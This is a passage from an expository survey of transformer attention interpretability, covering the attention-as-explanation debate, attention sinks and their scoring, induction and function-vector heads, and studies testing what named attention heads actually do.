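This product tends to be small whenever *f(x)* is short, so both tests partly detect the same short vector. The gradient still adds some information because it also depends on whether later layers respond to the vector's direction.

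### A test with known answers

Translation offers a better check because people can mark which word translates which. Kobayashi and colleagues trained a German-to-English transformer five times with different random seeds. For each English word, they picked the German word with the largest weight or the largest contribution. They then measured the error rate of these pairs against hand-made alignments, so lower numbers are better.

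| How the pairs were chosen | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Average over layers, English word as output | 68.4 | 62.9 |
| Best layer, English word as output | 47.7 | 41.4 |
| Average over layers, English word as input | 68.5 | 60.4 |
| Best layer, English word as input | 29.8 | 25.0 |

Contributions did better than weights in every comparison. The best result, 25.0 (lower is better), beat the established alignment program fast_align (28.4) but not GIZA++ (21.0), another established program. Earlier researchers had concluded from weights that attention in translation models gives only noisy alignments, but part of that noise came from using weights as the measure.

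Changing the step at which researchers read the attention reduced error much more than switching from weights to contributions did. A translation model produces an English word at one step and receives it as input at the next, and researchers can read the attention for that word at either step. Reading it at the input step instead of the output step lowered the best weight-based error from 47.7 to 29.8. Someone who switched to contributions but kept reading the attention at the output step would still have underestimated the model.

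Contribution length also has limits. Two terms of length 0.4 pointing in opposite directions sum to zero, and a long term may lie in a direction that no later component uses. Contribution length describes what a head writes to the residual stream more accurately than attention weight does, but testing whether the model relies on that output still requires an intervention.

### Whether attention explains a decision

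A separate argument concerned whether attention weights explain individual predictions. Developers of text classifiers often showed users a heat map of these weights as the reason for a decision. The networks in *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) were mostly BiLSTMs, which read a text word by word in both directions, so the vector at each word already contains information about neighbouring words. A single attention layer averages these vectors, and the classifier makes its prediction from the average.

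Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention explains a prediction, it should agree with other measures of a word's importance. They compared it with gradients and with the effect of deleting each word, using a rank correlation that is 0 for no agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. For film reviews, the average correlation with gradients was 0.37. For posts about baseball or hockey, it was 0.08 in one class and 0.13 in the other. When they replaced the BiLSTM with a simple network that processes each word separately, the correlation was about 0.65 on both tasks.

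They also reasoned that different attention should lead to a different prediction. They shuffled each text's weights 100 times, and the prediction often barely moved. Then they searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the predicted probability by no more than 0.01. The weights they found often differed by close to the maximum possible amount. In one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative weights highlighted "was", but the classifier gave the review a 1% probability of being positive in both cases.

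In an exception to this pattern, moving the attention usually changed the prediction when the classifier judged from hospital notes that a patient had diabetes. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words reveal the diagnosis. In the other tasks, the evidence may be spread over many words, or the BiLSTM may have copied it to many positions.

*Is Attention Interpretable?* (Serrano and Smith, 2019) uses a less demanding test. It examines only whether attention weights identify which vectors matter to the last part of the classifier, not how those vectors relate to the original words. Serrano and Smith set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the rest to add up to 1, and checked whether the decision changed. Their main networks attend to whole sentences. In about 8–12% of documents, removing the most-attended sentence changed the decision but removing a random sentence did not. The reverse was much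 rarer, so high weights do give some indication of which vectors matter. But in 84–90% of documents, neither removal changed the decision.

That last figure is weak evidence against attention, since several sentences in a document may each be enough to show that it is about sport. Serrano and Smith therefore removed items one after another until the decision changed. If attention ranks importance well, removing items in its order should change the decision after few removals. Removing them in order of their gradients often took fewer removals than using attention. For every network with an encoder (a component that mixes information between neighbouring words or sentences), documents where gradients did better outnumbered those where attention did better by at least 1.6 to 1. Without an encoder, attention did about as well as gradients or better. This agrees with the result for the simple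 network in *Attention is not Explanation* and suggests that mixing between positions is a large part of the problem.

### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the search for alternative weights. The search chose weights separately for each text, without using the part of the network that normally computes them. An average film review has 179 words, each with its own weight, and the weights only had to reproduce a single number. It is unsurprising that many sets of weights could do this, but nobody had shown that a trained network would produce them.

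Wiegreffe and Pinter first trained models with attention forced to be uniform, a baseline the earlier work lacked. The F1 score (a measure of accuracy, with 1 as perfect) fell from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes task and from 0.902 to 0.879 on film reviews. On two news tasks it fell by less than 0.01. If a classifier hardly needs attention, being able to change its attention weights freely is weak evidence about attention in general, so they dropped those two tasks.

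They also retrained the ordinary classifier with eight random seeds. For patients without diabetes, changing only the seed produced quite different attention weights, so it is less striking that the search found different weights too. On a set of short film-review sentences, the weights were stable across seeds.

Next they trained a whole network to disagree with the original one about attention while agreeing about predictions. For each text, training minimised

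$$\mathcal{L}=\mathrm{TVD}(\hat y_a,\hat y_b)-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a\,\Vert\,\alpha_b)$$

The first term is the difference between the new network's predictions and the original's, the second is the difference between their attention weights, and λ sets how much the second counts. The resulting networks can generate their alternative weights themselves, on texts they have not seen. On film reviews, one of them had an F1 score of 0.905, as good as the original's, with an attention difference of 0.615 out of a possible 0.693. Jain and Wallace's central claim therefore held up under a fairer test, although moving the attention further from the original generally worsened predictions more than their search had suggested.

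Finally, Wiegreffe and Pinter used various sets of weights in a much simpler classifier that processes each word without its context. If the weights are larger for informative words, they should improve the classifier's performance.

| Weights given to the simple classifier | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short reviews | Long reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple classifier | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
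| Taken from the original BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Taken from the network trained to differ | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights were more useful than weights the simple classifier learned on its own. The alternative weights did worse than uniform ones on both sets of reviews. This is good evidence that ordinary training makes attention favour words that are informative about the task.

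It is weaker evidence that the original weights are the truer explanation. A BiLSTM trained to attend to "was" can move the information from "waste" to that position before the attention layer reads it. The simple classifier can't do this, so it fails with the same weights. Its failure shows that "was" is uninformative on its own, but the BiLSTM may still have used the vector at "was".

The two sides therefore established different things, most of them compatible. Jain and Wallace showed that the words a heat map highlights aren't the only set that could have led a BiLSTM to its decision. Serrano and Smith showed that ranking inputs by attention is an inefficient way to find what such a classifier needs. Wiegreffe and Pinter showed that the weights are nevertheless far from arbitrary. They concluded that whether attention explains a decision depends on whether the explanation must be faithful,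 meaning that it describes how the network reached the decision, or only plausible to a person.

Later researchers tried to make attention more faithful. *Order in the Court* (2021) lists several attempts, including training methods that guide the weights and versions of attention that select only a few words. It also cites a more basic objection from Bastings and Filippova, who asked why attention needs to be a faithful explanation when other measures of word importance exist. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) notes that both sides of the debate had relied mainly on experiments, which leaves open how far their results extend to other networks.

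None of these classifiers was a modern transformer, so the figures don't carry over to BERT's heads. The mixing problem does carry over, because a transformer's residual stream also collects information from other positions. By the middle layers, attention to the position of "Anna" may bring in information about the whole clause. Clark and colleagues said they had a different aim, which was to find out what a model has learned. For that purpose, a head that tracks direct objects would count as a finding even if some predictions didn't depend on it. This is a reasonable defence of the claim that head 8-10 attends from objects to verbs, but not of a claim that BERT uses the head to find objects. Kadem and Zheng make the same distinction, treating attention maps as a source of hypotheses that ablation has to confirm.

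### Turning attention into a sink score

The separator pattern turned out to be common. In models that generate text from left to right, the sink is usually the first token, which is often a special token marking the beginning of the text. To say how strong a sink is, researchers have to reduce thousands of attention maps to one number. Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, use a score that Gu and colleagues introduced. For a head *h* in layer *l*, it averages the attention that position *j* receives from itself and every later position in a text of *T* tokens. It then counts the share of all heads whose average exceeds a threshold ε:

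$$\bar\alpha^{\,l,h}_j=\frac{1}{T-j+1}\sum_{i=j}^{T}\alpha^{\,l,h}_{i,j},\qquad \mathrm{Sink}^{\epsilon}_j=\frac{1}{LH}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbf 1\big(\bar\alpha^{\,l,h}_j>\epsilon\big)$$

*L* is the number of layers and *H* the number of heads in each. The usual threshold is 0.3, so a head with an average of 0.31 counts fully and one with 0.29 does not count at all. With this threshold, 93% of the heads in Llama-2-7B have a sink at the first token.

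Kiya and colleagues wanted to know why the first position attracts attention even when an ordinary word stands there. The first token has no earlier tokens to attend to, so it can attend only to itself. They forced the 16th token to do the same, and in Llama-2-7B the sink score at that position rose from 0.007 to 0.840. Changing the first token's position code did little to reduce the sink in any of the five models. The table gives the score at position 16 when the 16th token can attend only to itself, for texts of 64 tokens.

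| Model | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.3 | ε = 0.4 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.925 | 0.840 | 0.531 | 0.010 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.912 | 0.742 | 0.453 | 0.012 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.190 | 0.151 | 0.087 | 0.030 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.753 | 0.509 | 0.217 | 0.018 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.698 | 0.470 | 0.170 | 0.005 |

According to Kiya and colleagues, the overall trends are the same at all four thresholds, so the finding that self-attention can create a sink doesn't depend on choosing 0.3. But the claim that most heads in Llama-2-7B now have a sink at this position is true at 0.4 and false at 0.5. The ranking of the models also depends on the threshold. Mistral has by far the weakest effect at the first three thresholds and the strongest at the last.

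The length of the text also affects the score. If every token spread its attention evenly, the first token would receive 1 from itself, ½ from the second token, ⅓ from the third and so on. Over 16 tokens, the average would be 3.38/16, or 0.21, which exceeds a threshold of 0.2 even without a sink. Over 64 tokens, it would be 0.07. Kiya and colleagues had this problem when they gave the models a single word repeated 16 times. Llama-2-7B scored 0.959 at a threshold of 0.2 but 0.0001 at 0.3. For short texts, researchers should compare the average with what even attention would give, as Clark and colleagues did when they compared attention to BERT's separators with a share of 1/64.

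Another choice is whether to include the beginning-of-text token. Mistral-7B has a first-position score of 0.98 with the token and 0.03 without it. Both numbers are correct, but a study that left the token out would report that Mistral hardly has a sink, although almost all of its heads have one in normal use.

### Models that need another definition

Some studies need to identify where in the network a sink appears. In *Before Attention Sinks Form*, Yang and Song (2026) ignore the attention from the first 16 tokens, which avoids much of the problem with short texts. They count a sink as formed at the first layer where at least half of the heads give the first token more than 0.3 of their attention on average.

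This definition assumes that every layer can attend to the first token and that a sink persists once it forms. These assumptions fail in two recent models. In GPT-OSS, whether later tokens can attend to the first position depends on the layer's type of attention, so a low score may only mean that they couldn't attend to it. Yang and Song therefore measure this model only at layers with full attention. In Qwen3.6, sink-like states can disappear and come back, so the first layer to pass the threshold doesn't mark a lasting change. Yang and Song treat this model's sinks as a recurring process.

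Even where the definition works, the layer at which it identifies a sink can depend on prompt length. In one set of 50 prompts, Qwen3 formed a sink at layer 3 for 10 and at layer 7 for 40. With prompts of 256 tokens, 499 of 500 first crossed the threshold at layer 7. A researcher who used only long prompts would conclude that the layer is fixed.

Sinks often occur together with massive activations, which are entries of the residual stream that are far larger than the rest. But the two don't always occur together, so looking for massive activations can't replace the threshold on attention. In Qwen3, the massive activation appeared at layer 6 in both groups of prompts, but the sink formed earlier in one group and later in the other. In Llama-3.2-3B, Kiya and colleagues found massive activations at every position when the text was one word repeated 64 times, although the sink score was zero.

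Models that process images also have sinks, and whether the threshold matters can depend on the model. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) defines a visual sink as a piece of the image, outside the object in question, that receives more than 100 times an even share of attention. It tests a rule that detects sinks from the model's internal vectors. In the model families with full attention, the rule found every sink at any cut-off from 0.4 to 0.9. In Gemma-4, more than half of its detections did not meet the definition at any cut-off, and above 0.7 it began to miss sinks that did meet it. The paper adds that the 100-fold limit is arbitrary, so some of the extra detections may be weaker sinks.

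### What removing sink heads shows

If attending to a sink is a way of doing nothing, heads that do it most of the time should be dispensable. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) ranks heads by the attention they give to the beginning-of-text token and sets the output of the highest-ranked ones to zero. According to *Surgical Repair of Collapsed Attention Heads in ALiBi Transformers* (2026), this had a negligible effect on the accuracy of Gemma-3, Llama-3.1 and Qwen3 on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects.

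The result supports the practical claim that a sink score can identify heads to remove, but only for the task tested. The ranking also came from MMLU questions, and a head that is idle on those may be active on other kinds of text. BERT's head 8-10, for example, is idle until a direct object appears. The result also covers only one form of ablation, setting outputs to zero.

A second experiment in *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* shows that the score does not measure uselessness in general. Its pruning method can remove whole layers (attention and MLP) or only their attention modules. In Gemma-3-4B, removing 4 whole layers saves as much as removing 23 of the 34 attention modules. With the same sink ranking, removing only attention did far more damage. Removing two-thirds of a model's attention is drastic, so the top-ranked heads may still be redundant. But many attention modules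 further down the ranking are necessary, even though they also attend to the sink.

### Empty, useful or necessary

The most direct evidence that sinks move little information again comes from vector lengths. *Beyond the Sink Interpretation* (2026) examines a model that controls a robot using camera images and written instructions. In one early layer, the beginning-of-text token received 0.780 of the attention, all the words of the instruction together received 0.112, and the images received 0.012. The typical lengths of their value vectors were 0.73, 6.19 and 12.50, respectively. Multiplying each share by the typical length gives about 0.57 for the beginning-of-text token, 0.69 for the instruction and 0.15 for the images. This estimate is rough because it multiplies averages and leaves out the output matrix, but it puts the beginning-of-text token slightly below the instruction, even though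 the token received about seven times as much attention.

A first-token sink also can't carry much information, because the first token attends only to itself. Its vector is the same whatever text follows, so attending to it can't bring in anything about the rest of the prompt. *BOS Summary* (2026) removes this restriction by letting the first token attend to the whole prompt before the model begins to answer. This improved reasoning about both text and images in several models without any retraining. Later tokens can evidently use information at the sink position when there is some, so its usual lack of information doesn't mean that the model ignores that position.

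A sink can be necessary even when it is empty, because the softmax forces a head's weights to add up to 1, so a head with no information to move must still put its attention somewhere. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) proves that a sink is necessary for a task in which the model must use the content of earlier tokens when a trigger appears and ignore it otherwise. Without a sink, the ordinary tokens would keep large weights at every position. The model could ignore them only by shrinking their value vectors to almost nothing, but then it would have nothing to use when the trigger appeared.

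The proof shows that a network with one attention layer must have a sink at every position without a trigger, and that a deeper network must have one at one or more positions. The paper also constructs a network that solves the task with no sink, using attention weights that don't have to add up to 1, so the sink in this task is caused by the softmax. The task resembles what head 8-10 seems to do in BERT, but a language model's heads do many other things, and the theorem doesn't show that all of the model's sinks are needed.

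These results are easier to reconcile when we separate three things a researcher might remove: the head, the content of the sink, and the sink itself. Suppose a head gives a sink 0.8 of its attention and two ordinary tokens 0.1 each. If their value vectors have lengths of 0.05, 2 and 2, they contribute 0.04, 0.2 and 0.2. Setting the sink's value vector to zero removes only the 0.04. If we instead hide the sink from the head, the softmax divides all the attention between the two ordinary tokens, so each has a weight of 0.5 and contributes 1.0, five times as much as before. The first intervention would suggest that the sink does nothing, and the second that the head can't work properly without it.

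This also fits an earlier finding about very long texts, which Yang and Song cite. Models that discard old tokens to save memory generate more stable text if they keep the first few. Dropping those tokens is like hiding the sink, so it can make the text less stable even if their content is useless.

*Beyond the Sink Interpretation* uses three interventions to separate these possibilities. The first sets the value vector of the beginning-of-text token to zero without changing any attention weights, which tests whether the content matters. The second replaces that vector with the one from a different camera observation, which tests whether the content is specific to the situation. The third hides the token and lets the remaining weights grow, which tests whether the head relies on the token to absorb attention. A researcher who ran only one of these could conclude that a sink is useless or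 that it is essential, depending on the intervention.

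## Checking what an attention head is said to do

Researchers usually describe what an attention head does by giving it a name, such as "induction head", "retrieval head" or "factual head". They normally score every head on a single task and name the highest-scoring ones after it. Readers then tend to assume that the head does the same thing on any text and that the model needs it for the task. Both assumptions can be false even when the score is correct.

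### Induction heads

An induction head continues a sequence that has occurred before. Suppose a model has processed "fox lamp seven fox". In an early layer, one head attends from each token to the one before it and copies that token's identity forward, so the position of "lamp" also records that "fox" came before it. In a later layer, the induction head forms a query at the second "fox" that matches the keys of positions preceded by "fox". It attends to "lamp" and makes "lamp" more likely as the next token. The rule works for any pair of tokens, so researchers can test for it with random sequences that no model could have memorised.

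Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, defined an induction head by this behaviour on repeated random tokens. It must attend to the token that came next last time, and it must raise that token's probability. They proposed that such heads might be responsible for most in-context learning in large language models. By in-context learning they meant that a model predicts the later tokens of a text better than the earlier ones, and they scored it as

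$$\text{score} = \overline{L}_{500} - \overline{L}_{50}$$

Here *L* is the loss on the 500th or 50th token, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that token, and the bar is an average over texts. In trained models, the average loss is about 0.4 lower at token 500 than at token 50, so the model gives a typical token about 1.5 times (e^0.4) as much probability at the later position.

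Olsson and colleagues followed 34 models through training. In those with more than one layer, the gap between loss on early and late tokens in the context grew from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens. Induction heads formed over the same period. One-layer models, which can't combine two heads in sequence, showed neither change. When the researchers changed the design so that each key could include information about the previous token, the gap grew in one-layer models too. The strongest evidence came from ablation, which showed that induction heads produced almost all of the gap in small attention-only models.

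For large models, the evidence was mostly that the two changes happened together, and the researchers had no ablations at full scale. They warned that some other mechanism might form at the same time and cause part of the improvement. They also noted that a constant gap does not imply a constant mechanism. A model whose losses fall from 3.0 and 2.6 to 2.5 and 2.1 has improved a great deal, but the gap between the two losses is still 0.4.

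In-context learning can also mean few-shot learning, in which a prompt gives several solved examples of a task, such as countries with their capitals, and the model has to solve a new one. Olsson and colleagues acknowledged this meaning but preferred to use the loss, because it does not depend on a choice of tasks. Many later papers nevertheless treated induction heads as the main mechanism of few-shot learning.

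### Measuring few-shot accuracy instead

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, tested that view in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters: seven Pythia models, four versions of GPT-2, and Llama 2. They compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose average output on a task can make the model perform that task without any useful examples. They scored each head *a* in two ways:

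$$S_I(a)=\sum_{i=1}^{50} a_{r'_i\to r_{i+1}},\qquad S_{FV}(a)=f(\tilde p\mid a:=\bar a)[y]-f(\tilde p)[y]$$

To compute a head's induction score, Yin and Steinhardt give the model a sequence of 50 random tokens followed by a copy of the same sequence. They add up the head's attention weights from each token in the second copy to the token that came after it in the first, then rescale the sum to lie between 0 and 1. For the function-vector score, they shuffle the answers in a few-shot prompt so that the examples no longer demonstrate the task. They then replace the head's output with its average output on intact prompts, ā, and measure how much this raises the probability of the correct answer *y*.

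The top 2% of heads by induction score are mostly different from the top 2% by function-vector score. Seven models had no overlap, and the rest had 5–15%. But function-vector heads typically had higher induction scores than 90–95% of all heads, and induction heads had similarly high function-vector scores. Ablating many induction heads therefore tends to ablate some function-vector heads too.

Yin and Steinhardt measured accuracy on 19 tasks that they had not used to score the heads, with ten solved examples in each prompt. They ablated between 1% and 20% of heads by replacing their outputs with averages. Removing induction heads hurt accuracy more than removing random heads, as earlier studies had found, but removing function-vector heads hurt it even more. They then repeated the experiment, but when ablating one kind of head, they spared any head that scored in the top 2% for the other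 kind. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads now hurt accuracy about as much as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads still hurt it a lot. The two kinds mattered about equally only in the 70-million-parameter model.

The loss gap gave the opposite ranking. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected the gap more than removing function-vector heads did, although the difference shrank as models grew.

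Much of the old claim still holds. Induction heads exist, they copy repeated sequences, and they account for nearly all of the loss gap in small attention-only models. They also affect that gap in larger models, though nobody has shown that they account for most of it there. But in models above a billion parameters, their effect on the loss gap does not show that they account for few-shot learning. They may still matter to few-shot learning during training. In the Pythia models, induction heads appear around step 1,000 of 143,000, when few-shot accuracy starts to rise. Function-vector heads appear around step 16,000, and many of them had high induction scores earlier in training. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that the simpler induction mechanism helps a model learn the more complex function-vector mechanism. Researchers could test this by removing induction heads during training.

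The comparison between function-vector heads and induction heads slightly favored the function-vector heads. The function-vector score measures a head's effect on few-shot answers, so heads that rank highly on it should matter for few-shot accuracy, while the induction score measures only attention on random tokens. This weakens the comparison between the two groups but not the comparison of induction heads with random heads.

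Removing random heads as a baseline can also damage a model. *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?* (Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing about 16% of heads at random from Llama-3.1-70B lowered its accuracy at completing abstract patterns from 71.5% to below 50%. So when researchers ablate many heads at once, an ablation that harms accuracy no more than a random one can still cause a large loss.

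A more serious objection concerns what counts as induction. Olsson and colleagues suggested that the same heads also match tokens that are similar but not identical. According to *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023), the heads with the largest effect in GPT-J attend to the answers in the solved examples, much as an induction head might. Yet several of them show no induction pattern on repeated random tokens. Calling these "fuzzy" induction heads could preserve more of the old claim, but it would require a score that identifies them.

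### Looking at ordinary text

Anthropic researchers found clear cases of fuzzy induction when they examined heads on a broad range of text. Their paper, *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), presents a tool that shows where a head attends across many texts and which concepts account for the match between query and key. One head in Claude Haiku 3.5 attends from "gleam" in a poem to the line break after "dream". It matches the vowel sound instead of the word, then copies what it finds, as a literal induction head would. The induction score misses this because it counts only exact token matches.

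Another head's role came from a study of how the model decides where to break a line, a task in which the head helps compute the width of the current line. On general text, it also attends between the pieces of long words, such as from "ability" to "interpret", and between the two tokens of a year, such as from "776" to "1" in 1776. Luger and colleagues found that the head's queries, keys and outputs form separate clusters for the three behaviours. They are fairly confident that one head performs several unrelated jobs.

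Even a correct list of a head's behaviours can leave out their limits. The year examples suggested that the head responds to every year from 1000 to 1999. When the researchers changed only the year in a prompt, the head attended strongly for years from 1000 to 1986 but not for later ones.

A broader description may fit a head better than several narrow ones. Earlier work had found a head that selects the answer to multiple-choice questions. None of the texts on which this head was most active were multiple-choice questions, but what it did on them seemed related to selecting an answer. It appears to find whatever the model has marked as relevant and copy it, such as a speaker's name in a dialogue. The researchers' best guess is that this is one general behaviour, but they are not fully convinced because they can't yet describe it precisely enough to predict when the head will act.

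Controlled sentences can also make a role look clearer than it is. For a head that responds to places, Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to one country, although one was foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended more strongly from the country's name to the foreign city than to any of the others. The head's queries and keys matched this behavior, since a country's query pointed away from the keys of its own cities. The pattern is real but covers only part of what the head does. On ordinary text, some of the head's strongest examples did not involve places, and others involved places from the same region with no odd one out.

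These are case studies of a few heads, so we can't use them to estimate how often heads are misnamed. They also rely mainly on attention and the model's internal vectors, so they don't show whether these behaviours depend on the heads.

### Moving a head's output to another prompt

Names such as "addition head" can imply that a head carries an instruction the model could use in other prompts. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* tests this by moving a head's output from a prompt for one computation into a prompt for another. If the output carries the instruction to add, the model should add when given a subtraction prompt.

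The study examines Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B on arithmetic, comparisons, properties of digits, dates and times. It first looks for heads that pass three weaker tests. Removing the head must hurt performance on the task, a probe must be able to read task information from the head's output, and restoring the original output in the same prompt must recover the lost performance.

One head in Qwen, L0H0, passed all three tests for calculations with clock times. Removing the set of five heads it belongs to lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875, compared with at most 0.486 on other tasks. Restoring L0H0's output while the model processed the prompt repaired 82% of the damage from removing that head, but restoring it while the model produced the answer repaired only 6%. L0H0 therefore seems to help the model work out what to do.

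The study then moved the head's output from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt. This raised the log-probability of the addition prompt's answer by 1.209, which multiplies its probability by about 3.4. In a control where both prompts asked for the same computation, the log-probability rose by 1.338. So the head's output had carried over general information about the original prompt, and there was no sign of a specific instruction to add.

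The study uses two other controls. In one, the two prompts have the same answer but require different computations, to test whether a patch merely makes a familiar answer more likely. In the other, the patch puts a prompt's own output back, which should change nothing. The study also requires a patch to change the model's most likely answer, since a small rise in probability may not affect what the model writes. It reports results for eight representative heads or groups of heads that act mainly while the model processes the prompt, and none passed.

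A negative result means little unless the method can detect a transfer when there is one. As a positive control, the study added a known function vector to Qwen prompts that didn't make the task clear, which raised the success rate on a comparison task from 0.267 to 0.800. But the same vector had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite task. The study also trained a very small transformer to add and subtract. In one of three training runs, the network formed a compact internal state that could override the requested operation. Moving this state raised the rate of switched answers from 0.04 to 0.94, compared with 0.33 for the strongest control. The other two runs formed no strong state of this kind, so they couldn't test the method.

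The main experiment tried to make an attention head override an explicit instruction in a full-sized model. Neither positive control involved such an override, so the study does not conclude that heads carry no transferable instructions. Its complete set of controls also covers only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task, with 25 items per task and fixed wording. The result is good evidence that the three weaker tests don't establish transfer, but weak evidence that no head carries a transferable instruction.

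A failed transfer also doesn't show that a head is unimportant. A head can do a necessary job in its usual prompt, such as bringing two clock times together, without carrying an instruction that makes sense in any other prompt. The failure is evidence against the name given to a head only if that name implies such an instruction.

### Heads that seemed to favour the truth

In 2024, Ortu and colleagues studied prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by", which a model can complete by copying "Google" or recalling "Apple". They found a few heads that favoured the true answer. In two of these heads in GPT-2 small, they multiplied the last token's attention to the false answer by five, which raised the share of true answers from 4% to about 50%. More attention to "Google" favours "Apple" because these heads lower the probability of the token they attend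 to.

Some attention heads in GPT-2 are said to suppress false statements in the prompt. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (Campregher, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reproduced most of the original results, then replaced each false statement with a true one, such as that Apple developed the iPhone. Heads that suppress only falsehoods should do no harm in this test, but GPT-2 gave the true answer less than 90% of the time when the researchers strengthened the heads fivefold, and less than 70% at tenfold. The heads apparently suppress copying from the prompt whether the copied statement is true or false.

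A flaw in the prompts made the heads look better at recalling facts. In 62% of the GPT-2 prompts, the subject contained the answer, as in "Microsoft Office 2007". With the heads strengthened tenfold, GPT-2 gave the true answer for 71% of these prompts but only 23% of the rest. Once the heads had suppressed the false answer, the model could often copy the true one from the product's name. The gap was much smaller in Pythia-6.9B, which seems to recall more facts. Random heads in the same layers did not have this effect at moderate strengths, so the result depends on these particular heads.

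Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, found another problem with the data. The original study was supposed to include only facts that the model got right without the false statement, but GPT-2's first choice was correct for only 5,179 of the 10,000 prompts. The main results for GPT-2 and Pythia held after the researchers filtered the prompts properly. They then changed the word at the start of the prompt and, in a separate test, replaced the repeated sentence with a question. The table gives the percentage of true answers, counting only answers that matched the true fact or the false statement.

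| Prompt for GPT-2 small | Original model (%) | Two heads strengthened fivefold (%) |
|---|---|---|
| "Redefine", repeated sentence | 5.0 | 46.1 |
| "Review", repeated sentence | 1.9 | 30.8 |
| "Validate", repeated sentence | 6.3 | 50.2 |
| "Redefine", then a question | 49.8 | 94.0 |

Asking a question had a slightly larger effect than strengthening the heads, so the repeated wording caused much of the model's preference for the false answer. The 94.0% figure makes the result look better than it is because it leaves out about 1,400 of the 4,329 questions, for which the altered model gave some other answer. Across all the questions, true answers rose from 49.8% to 63.5%.

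The effect also varied by subject and model. Questions about vehicles and computers, whose product names often gave away the answer, made up over half of the GPT-2 prompts. In most other subject areas, GPT-2 still preferred the false answer after the researchers strengthened the heads. In Llama 3.1 8B, altering the most influential heads raised the share of true answers only from 15% to 22%. Dotsinski and colleagues can't tell whether the mechanism is spread over more heads in that model or their method failed to find the right ones.

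The heads do affect the output of GPT-2 and Pythia on these prompts, but "copy-suppression head" describes that effect better than "factual head". The label matters because someone who strengthened these heads to make a model more truthful could make it worse at repeating correct information from a document.

### Finding retrieval heads by what they write

Wu and colleagues searched for "retrieval heads", the attention heads responsible for finding facts in long documents, by hiding a short passage, the "needle", in a long irrelevant text. They scored each head by the share of needle tokens it copies into the answer, as *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) explains. A head counts as copying a token when the token it attends to most is in the needle and is also the token the model produces. *DySCO* (2026) reports that less than 5% of heads are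 retrieval heads by this measure.

This score can't identify a head that helps to produce an answer the needle does not contain word for word. Suppose a document mentions that Yuki lives next to the Eiffel Tower and the question is who has been to Paris. A useful head might attend to "Eiffel Tower" while making "Yuki" more likely. Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, measure what each head writes towards the correct answer:

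$$\phi_j = u_y\cdot(\alpha_j W_O v_j),\qquad S=\sum_{j\in\text{needle}}\phi_j-\frac{n}{N-n}\sum_{j\notin\text{needle}}\phi_j$$

The model uses the vector *u* to turn the residual stream into a score for the answer *y*, so φ is the amount that position *j* adds to that score through this head. Unlike contribution length, φ also depends on the direction of the output. In the researchers' illustration, one head gives "Eiffel Tower" a weight of 0.30 but adds almost nothing to the score for "Yuki", while another gives it 0.08 and adds 1.3.

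The second sum corrects for heads that favour the answer wherever they attend. If the needle has *n* = 10 tokens in a text of *N* = 1,010, the rest of the text is 100 times as long, so its total is divided by 100. A head that adds 1.3 from the needle and 20 from everything else scores 1.3 − 0.2 = 1.1.

Gema and colleagues tested the score on NoLiMa, a set of long texts whose questions share few words with the needle. They ablated the 50 highest-ranked heads by replacing each head's query with an average one, which stops the query from directing attention based on the text. The table gives Qwen3-8B's results on ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with the correct answer from 0 to 1.

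| How the researchers ranked the heads | ROUGE-L after ablation |
|---|---|
| No heads removed | 0.401 |
| Copying score, on questions with literal answers | 0.292 |
| Copying score, on NoLiMa questions | 0.337 |
| Attention to the needle minus attention elsewhere | 0.148 |
| Output from the needle minus output from elsewhere | 0.000 |

Measuring output explains only part of the improvement. The fourth row uses the new formula with attention weight in place of φ, and on the same questions this version accounts for more than half of the fall from 0.337 to zero. In Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3.1-32B, attention and output did about equally well in this formula. In Gemma-3-27B, attention did better. Removing the top 20 heads chosen by attention left a score of 0.118, compared with 0.369 for those chosen by output. Across the six models, output was still the more reliable guide.

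The test could also be circular, because removing heads chosen for pushing towards the right answer might lower the score whether or not they retrieve anything. To check this, the researchers removed heads that push towards the answer mainly from text outside the needle, and performance stayed near its original level. Removing the top-ranked heads left performance on arithmetic and recall of well-known facts almost unchanged, which supports calling them retrieval heads.

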